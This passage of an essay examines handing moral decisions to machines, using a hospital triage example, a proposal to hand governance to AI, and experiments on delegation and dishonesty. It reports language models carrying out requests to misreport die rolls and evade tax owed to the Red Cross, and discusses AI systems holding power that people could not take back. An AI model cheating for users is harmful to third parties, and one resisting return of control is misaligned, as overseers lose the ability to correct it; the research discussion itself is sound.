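They are right that none of this is inevitable, but refusing to delegate also needs a moral justification, and the freedom to refuse does not supply one. A rescue robot that reached two drowning swimmers would have to choose between them, but if a law kept robots out of such situations, some swimmers would drown. Formosa and Ryan make a similar point about the woman in the car. A simple alcohol lock will strand her every time, whereas a car that could assess her reasons might let her drive. It might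 also let a drunk man drive because he had invented a violent partner, so a more sensitive machine would make new mistakes.

The two sides also disagree about whether people can confine machines instead of giving them morals. Robbins has proposed "envelopment", which means that people know a machine's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it can't accidentally hit anyone, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink might. Self-driving cars would need zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside those zones would still be at risk from human drivers. Even inside a zone, a car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get through the fence.

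If self-driving cars are safer, this is a strong objection to confining them. The hospital's program raises a different difficulty, which is that confinement can prevent surprises but does not remove a moral decision that the machine was bought to make. The program would be very easy to envelop. It could read a fixed set of records and print a list, and the hospital could know everything Robbins requires it to know. Thirty patients would still go without the drug because of that list.

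Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer that one machine in a laboratory won't have this effect, and that people could still practise in their relationships, in planning their own lives, and through novels and even video games. They think it would be perverse to refuse to create a better decision maker just so people could keep making worse choices. Sison and Redín doubt that these kinds of practice are equivalent.

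That doubt is reasonable, since no doctor learns to rank patients by reading novels. It matters to patients as well as doctors, because staff who haven't ranked anyone for five years may not notice when the program starts to go wrong. The hospital could ask them to rank a sample of patients every month without seeing the program's list, and then compare the two. This would keep them in practice and test the program, but it would use up some of the time the program was supposed to save.

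Several machine ethicists also favour limits of this kind. In a paper with colleagues, Adam Poulsen recommends "limited moral freedom". He would let a care robot adapt to a patient's values in situations its designers have settled in advance, but he wouldn't want a surgical robot to reason about ethics, because an interruption could injure the patient. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson would keep a person involved where people disagree about what is right. That condition would require the hospital to keep a person involved, since people disagree about whether the young should come before the old.

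### When deferring may be a duty

Formosa and Ryan argue that people may sometimes hand over a moral decision. Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, gives a reason to think they sometimes must. To defer to someone on a moral question is to accept her judgement because she is more likely to be right, without working out the answer oneself. Enoch grants that there is something fishy about this. It is sensible to ask a friend the way to the station and simply believe her, but it would be odd to ask her whether eating meat is wrong and believe her answer in the same way.

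His argument, applied to the hospital, runs as follows:

1. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise the risk that they will do wrong.
2. If a program makes fewer wrong choices between patients than a doctor does, she lowers that risk by deferring to it.
3. Therefore, other things being equal, she ought to defer to it.

The argument does not require the expert to be human. Suppose that in 100 choices about which of two patients gets a drug, the doctor would make the wrong choice 10 times and the program 4 times. If she insists on her own judgement, about six more people will wrongly go without the drug.

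The philosopher Alison Hills is the best-known critic of moral deference. She argues that normal adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts, although she allows that deferring is probably best in some situations. The usual worry is that people who defer may do the right thing without understanding why it is right. They can't explain the act to anyone or work out what to do when the next case is slightly different, and they deserve less credit for the act.

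This objection is strongest when little depends on the answer. If a man is deciding whether to forgive a friend for a small slight, it may be better for him to think it through and get it slightly wrong than to follow an expert's instructions. The doctor's situation is different because she would gain the understanding while her patients suffered from her errors. A patient could fairly ask why he should go without a drug so that his doctor can understand ethics better.

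A better version of the objection is that the doctor's understanding will help later patients. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate even though a senior surgeon would do it more safely, because otherwise there would eventually be no senior surgeons. Similarly, it might be right to let doctors rank some patients themselves, with somebody checking the results. But here understanding matters because it reduces harm to other people, which is the sort of reason Enoch starts from, so the argument doesn't show that a doctor's understanding is in itself worth an extra death.

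The staff also need to be able to give reasons, because a patient who is left to die deserves a better explanation than "the program ranked you thirty-first". If the program's output includes reasons the staff can check, they may be able to defer to it and still learn something.

A greater difficulty for Enoch's argument is finding out whether the program is more reliable. The hospital can test the program's predictions by waiting to see who recovers. It can also test for some moral mistakes, because nearly everyone agrees that a patient's race or surname should not affect her place on the list. But if a woman of 30 and a man of 70 have the same chance of recovery, no later event will show which of them should have come first. If the hospital checks the program against a panel of ethicists, it is really deferring to the panel. Tests of how well language models answer moral questions have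 the same limitation. The duty to defer is therefore clearest for predictions and for avoiding recognised kinds of bias, and much less clear for deciding whose life should come first.

### Ranking the 50 patients

If the staff have a whole day to draw up the list, and nobody knows whether the program is better than they are, the views lead to similar advice. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could let the program estimate each patient's chance of recovery, much as Corti estimates the risk of a heart attack, and have the doctors decide. Misselhorn could accept this if the doctors really did decide. Formosa and Ryan's first requirement is met, since the patients' interests conflict, but their second is not, because people have time to decide. Enoch's argument doesn't yet apply.

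The views conflict in an emergency. Suppose an explosion sends 300 injured people to a hospital with six doctors. At two minutes per person, the doctors will need 100 minutes to rank them all, and they will treat nobody in that time. Formosa and Ryan think that robotic triage nurses should eventually be able to weigh one person's safety against another's. Misselhorn's second guideline makes no exception for urgency, and Sison and Redín reply that no hospital is obliged to put a machine in that position. But a hospital that refuses must accept the deaths the delay causes. Its doctors would also have to work so fast that they could hardly give each patient the careful personal judgement that makes a human decision valuable.

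The views also diverge if there is time but the program turns out to be better. Suppose trials confirm that the program chooses wrongly in 4 cases out of 100 and the doctors in 10, and that they make the same mistake in one case. They then disagree in 12 cases, and the program is right in 9 of them. By Enoch's argument, the doctors should follow the program, while Misselhorn would still not let it decide.

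A veto might reduce this conflict, depending on how the doctors used it. If they overruled the program whenever they disagreed with it, they would make 10 wrong choices, the same number as without it, compared with 4 if they never overruled it. If they overruled it in only four cases, where they knew something that wasn't in the records, and were right in three, they would correct three of the program's mistakes and add one, leaving 2. The duty to minimise wrongdoing would then support keeping a person in charge, but only if that person rarely intervened.

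The program still needs weights for age, urgency and time on the waiting list. Formosa and Ryan are right that moral disagreement can't be a reason to do nothing, because the hospital has to rank the patients somehow. But people can settle the weights in public and without hurry, before anyone falls ill, and there is no evidence that a program would do it better. The hospital therefore has good reason to keep this part of the decision and hand over the predictions and the arithmetic. This may not satisfy Misselhorn, since the program would still determine who was offered the drug. It would at least ensure that particular people had chosen the policy and could defend it to the patients who lost out.

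### Handing over most high-stakes decisions

In June 2026, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a far more ambitious proposal in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought. The post argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions, including how to govern society and use the resources of space, to AI systems that think carefully about moral questions and change their values when they find good reasons to.

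The argument is partly that AI systems could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and much faster. It is also that nearly every past society did terrible things without seeing anything wrong with them, so ours probably does too. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that we may be overlooking the suffering of wild animals in this way, and that people may one day be equally careless about the welfare of conscious machines. Advice from AI might not be enough to correct this. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it, and might ignore a machine's moral advice just as easily.

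Bentham's Bulldog does not want to hand over these decisions yet, and sets six conditions for doing so. There should be strong evidence that the AI systems have no hidden aims. They should be good at philosophy, perhaps better than the best humans, and willing to revise their values. Their preferences should be stable, changing only for good reasons, which Bentham's Bulldog says was not yet true of AI systems at the time. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions they would make. They should also have a record of good decisions in less serious matters, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the major decisions in consultation with them.

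The proposal resembles Enoch's argument applied to a whole civilisation, and it makes moral reliability much harder to test. Bentham's Bulldog says that giving people a veto would be like letting an amateur veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. But everybody agrees on what counts as winning at chess, and even an amateur can see who has won. Nothing comparable would show that an AI system had found the right way to treat wild animals. Bentham's Bulldog also expects the best future to look bizarre to people today. If so, they could not treat a bizarre recommendation as a sign of error, and might be unable to tell a moral discovery from a serious mistake.

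The other major difference from the hospital is that people might be unable to reverse the handover. A hospital can switch off its program and have its doctors draw up the list the next day, and it can compare its results with those of other hospitals. Bentham's Bulldog takes this danger seriously and recommends that any early handover include a legal process for taking power back. But the post also says that a full handover would eventually give AI systems control of the legal system. The process would then work only if those systems respected it, and people would need it most when they had reason to doubt that the systems would.

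Giving political rights to conscious AI systems, one suggested route to a handover, would be especially hard to reverse. The systems might become so numerous that they made nearly all the decisions. Bentham's Bulldog compares handing over power to electing representatives, but voters can remove representatives at the next election, while people who regretted giving the vote to billions of machines would be a tiny minority of the electorate. They might also have no right to take the vote away if the machines were conscious and had interests of their own. And after several generations without making important decisions, people might lose the ability to make them well.

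Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving power with people could be irreversible too, because humans have sometimes kept harmful institutions going for a very long time. The post also proposes that governments require leading AI systems from different companies to agree on a plan before any handover, so that no single company's values prevail. This would help less if the systems had learned the same mistakes from similar data. The point about human institutions is a good argument against a permanent ban on handing over decisions, but a weaker one for a complete handover, because people who keep power for now can still give it up later but may be unable to take it back once they do.

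Whether the hospital should buy its program can depend on whether it could reverse the decision. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the program will save one more life a month than the doctors would, and a 10% chance that a hidden flaw will cause ten extra deaths a month. If the hospital had to keep the program for ten years, the expected gain would be 108 lives and the expected loss 120, so it should not buy the program. If it could discover the flaw and switch the program off within three months, the expected loss would fall to 3 lives, and buying the program would be an excellent decision.

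## How people behave when a machine makes the moral choice

The hospital's calculation assumes that its staff will care as much about the patients after the program takes over the ranking as they did before. But people may behave worse when a machine acts for them, especially if they expect less blame. Psychologists and economists have tested this, mostly with small sums of money. The experiments show how people act and whom they blame, but can't settle who is responsible, because people sometimes excuse the guilty and blame the innocent.

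### Reporting die rolls through a machine

In a standard test of honesty, people see a die roll and report the result, and higher reports pay more. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had Americans report ten rolls at one cent per spot. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

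The first study had 597 participants. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to let a simple program do it. They gave the program its instructions in one of three ways:

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose what it should report for each of the six faces | About 75% |
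| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To make the rule-based program cheat, a participant has to tell it, for example, to report a six when the die shows a one. With the dial, she only has to turn it towards profit, and the program works out which rolls to falsify. Köbis and colleagues point out that people often pass up profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest or have others see them that way. A vague goal makes both easier to avoid, because the participant can tell herself that she never asked for a lie.

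Honesty also fell from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected, so vagueness can't fully explain the decline. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, compares delegating to a machine to a buffer that lowers one's own moral accountability. In a second study, 596 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern.

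The main weakness is how the researchers counted honest people. Only one of the seven dial settings qualified, so people who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, which is close to the actual result. But random settings would have put only one in six of the others at maximum profit, while the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half cheated to the full. The main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of counting honest people. The dial therefore probably increased cheating, but the 85% who were not honest include people who moved it one notch for a few extra cents.

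The three methods also differ in effort, since writing six rules takes longer than turning a dial. And vagueness explains the third study less well. In that study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words and could be as vague as they liked, yet they said only about 25% of their instructions asked for any cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, so some writers may have hinted at more than they admitted. Perhaps having to write a sentence also makes people notice what they are asking for.

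### Whether the delegate refuses

Each person in the third study wrote one instruction for a human delegate and one for a machine. They didn't ask for significantly more cheating from the machine, but the machines complied much more often. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out instructions to cheat fully 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. In this task and a later one about tax, human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, although refusing could cost them a bonus. The gap remained when the researchers secretly gave each kind of delegate the instructions meant for the other, so it didn't depend on how people address a machine.

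In the tax experiment, cheating had an obvious victim, the Red Cross, which received a 35% tax on declared income. The 695 delegators first earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had a delegate declare their income. The models complied less often here, but still carried out about 60% of requests to declare nothing. The delegators also wanted slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they intended machine delegates to declare 82.9% of their income and human delegates to declare 85.0%. Köbis and colleagues note that even a two-point difference could matter to a tax authority.

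These experiments may exaggerate the difference between human and machine delegates in ordinary work. A human delegate in the die-roll task could lose at most 50 cents by refusing, while a clerk might lose her job and would probably obey more often. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are poor evidence about 2026 models.

The researchers also tried adding a message to discourage the models from cheating. In the die-roll task, a general reminder about fairness and integrity usually stopped GPT-4, the oldest of the four, from cheating. The other three still complied with requests to cheat more often than not, unless the message flatly banned misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's own instruction. A dishonest user would be unlikely to add such a ban. A company could add it automatically, but it would have to anticipate every kind of cheating.

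If machines are more obedient than people, wider delegation could increase cheating even if nobody becomes greedier. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws this conclusion from the experiments, and Köbis and colleagues expect the same. The prediction assumes people will want to delegate, but in both the die-roll and tax studies, 74% of delegators said afterwards they would rather do such a task themselves in future. These tasks were short, though, and people may be more willing to delegate longer ones, such as a tax return that takes all weekend.

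### Moral outsourcing

Lufthansa's fares rose sharply after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The president of Germany's Federal Cartel Office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" for placing responsibility for an ethical decision on something outside oneself, often an algorithm. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can avoid blame this way.

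They had 149 people at a German university solve ten visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether her own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. For 76 of them the delegate was another person, and for 73 it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 points, worth €4, and set an amount for each possible choice and outcome. The average rewards, in points, were:

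| Available delegate and outcome | Used own answers | Delegated | Extra for delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, success | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 |
| Person, failure | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Algorithm, success | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm, failure | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.041). In 2021 Feier, Gogoll and Uhl concluded that delegators could rid themselves of guilt more easily by using a machine. In the published article (2022), they wrote instead about avoiding punishment, which is closer to what they measured, because the experiment recorded how other people treated delegators, not how guilty the delegators felt.

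The evidence is weaker than either wording suggests. The researchers compared delegating with not delegating inside each group but never tested whether the two groups differed. The difference between them is 4.43 − 0.97 = 3.46 points, and the published *p*-values imply that a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the kind of delegate had no effect. People who used the algorithm also received 3.22 extra points when it succeeded, nearly as many as when it failed. This looks more like mild approval of using the algorithm than forgiveness for its mistakes. Participants also did not clearly take advantage of any leniency. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

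More recent studies have looked at language models and other current AI systems. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) had people decide how to divide $10 between themselves and someone else. Those who attributed more responsibility to an AI system were also more likely to involve it in the decision. This fits the idea that people use AI to shift responsibility, but the causation could run the other way, since people who have already used the AI have a motive to say it was responsible.

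*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* gives some evidence about whether people resent the choice to delegate. In some rounds a participant's partner had chosen to let a language model decide, and in others the model took over at random. Participants were about equally generous in both cases, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour. If they had thought it wrong to delegate, they would probably have been less generous to partners who chose to. Most considered open delegation appropriate. When they could delegate secretly, they delegated about 41% of their own decisions.

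Even if people do go easier on someone who used a machine, she may not deserve it. Feier and colleagues attribute the leniency they found to a subtle tendency in behaviour, not ethical reflection. Anger can also be misdirected. They note that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

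### Who people think should decide

Before anything goes wrong, observers are often much less tolerant of a machine making a moral decision than of a human making it. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies of online participants in the United States and Canada. In most of them, people rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for a human or a machine to make a decision. In the first study, with 242 participants, life-and-death decisions on the road scored 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for a computer program. In the second, with 241, parole decisions scored 3.42 for a committee and 1.80 for a computer.

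To test whether people simply expect machines to decide badly, Bigman and Gray told participants how some decisions turned out. In one story, a doctor or a computer decides whether a child should have an operation that could save him from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him. Even when the operation succeeded, participants rated the computer's role at 2.71 and the doctor's at 3.43. This fits Susienka's view that people can object to a machine's decision even when it is correct.

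But many people gave up their preference for a human when they saw that the computer was more accurate. If the doctor and the computer were both right 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the computer. If the computer was right 95% of the time, 72% chose it. Other participants rated only the doctor or only the computer, and a higher success rate did not significantly raise their ratings. When another 100 people could choose a doctor, a computer, or a doctor advised by a computer, 64 chose the advised doctor, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer alone.

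Participants' beliefs about the machine's mind partly explained their ratings. The less they thought it could think or feel, the less willing they generally were to let it decide. This doesn't support claim 3, because it concerns when people approve of delegating, and someone can disapprove of a choice only if she already thinks there is something to judge. Only one of two direct tests supported the explanation. People were more willing to let a military officer order a drone strike when the story described him as more able to think and feel. But they found a computer that spoke with emotion and claimed to have feelings no more acceptable than one with a flat voice, although they credited it with slightly more feeling.

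Bigman and Gray tested only dramatic moral decisions, which is the most important limitation for claim 2. They acknowledge that people may also dislike machines making other kinds of decisions. Because they didn't compare these decisions with an ordinary task such as spam filtering, their results can't show that people treat moral tasks as a special category. The stories were also hypothetical, so the decisions had no real consequences.

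In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) studied actual delegation in a laboratory. Participants hesitated to let a machine do a task that affected a third party, and impartial observers were rather critical of those who delegated it. Neither doubts about the machine's usefulness nor a lack of trust in it explained this, so Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people object to using machines in moral matters as such. But other explanations remain possible, so the experiment left the cause of the aversion unknown.

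The later experiment with Feier found no such reluctance. It used visual puzzles instead of the earlier mathematical task because people may not believe that a machine would fail at mathematics. It also showed participants how often the delegate made mistakes. Whether people object to delegating may therefore depend on the task and on what they know about the machine.

Machines can also change the standard people use to judge a human. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* reports three experiments in which 1,811 participants judged drivers in accidents where somebody would be harmed whatever the driver did. Participants judged the driver of an ordinary car by whether she minimized harm. They gave more weight to moral rules when the driver was monitoring an automated car. The dilemmas were imaginary, but the results suggest that people could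 praise or blame a driver for the same action depending on which kind of car she was in.

### Choosing how to delegate

Although delegating to a machine can make people more selfish, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite for a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. One possible reason is that choosing a program in advance commits a player to cooperating before she is tempted to let others pay. In the die-roll task, by contrast, cheating had no bad consequences for the participant or her group.

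People can also distance themselves from a selfish choice without a machine. The same paper describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people who had to divide money through human agents tended to pick those who would give the least away. In a study by Köbis and colleagues, participants who chose a delegate by its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest delegates, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, in *Algorithms as partners in crime*, found that people made similar decisions whether a machine or another human was there to correct them. The presence of a machine may therefore matter less than whether it lets people act selfishly or dishonestly without admitting it.

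The die-roll experiments give the best evidence that the form of delegation matters, because the researchers assigned the forms at random and honesty varied greatly between them. A delegator therefore has a moral reason to choose the form carefully. If she can foresee that a vague goal will lead to more cheating, choosing it affects how other people are treated, which is the basis of the argument for claim 1. A company that designs the controls for thousands of customers has the same reason to be careful. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance, and always letting people do the task themselves if they prefer.

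This doesn't mean detailed rules are always better. A quarter of participants cheated even when they used rules, and a care robot with fixed rules may fail its owner in a situation nobody foresaw. A delegator can instead keep a broad goal and ask to see how pursuing it will affect people. If a hospital's program has a dial running from "fairness" to "savings", a manager can turn it without thinking about any particular patient. If the program also shows which patients would lose their treatment at each setting, she will find it much harder to tell herself that she only asked for savings.
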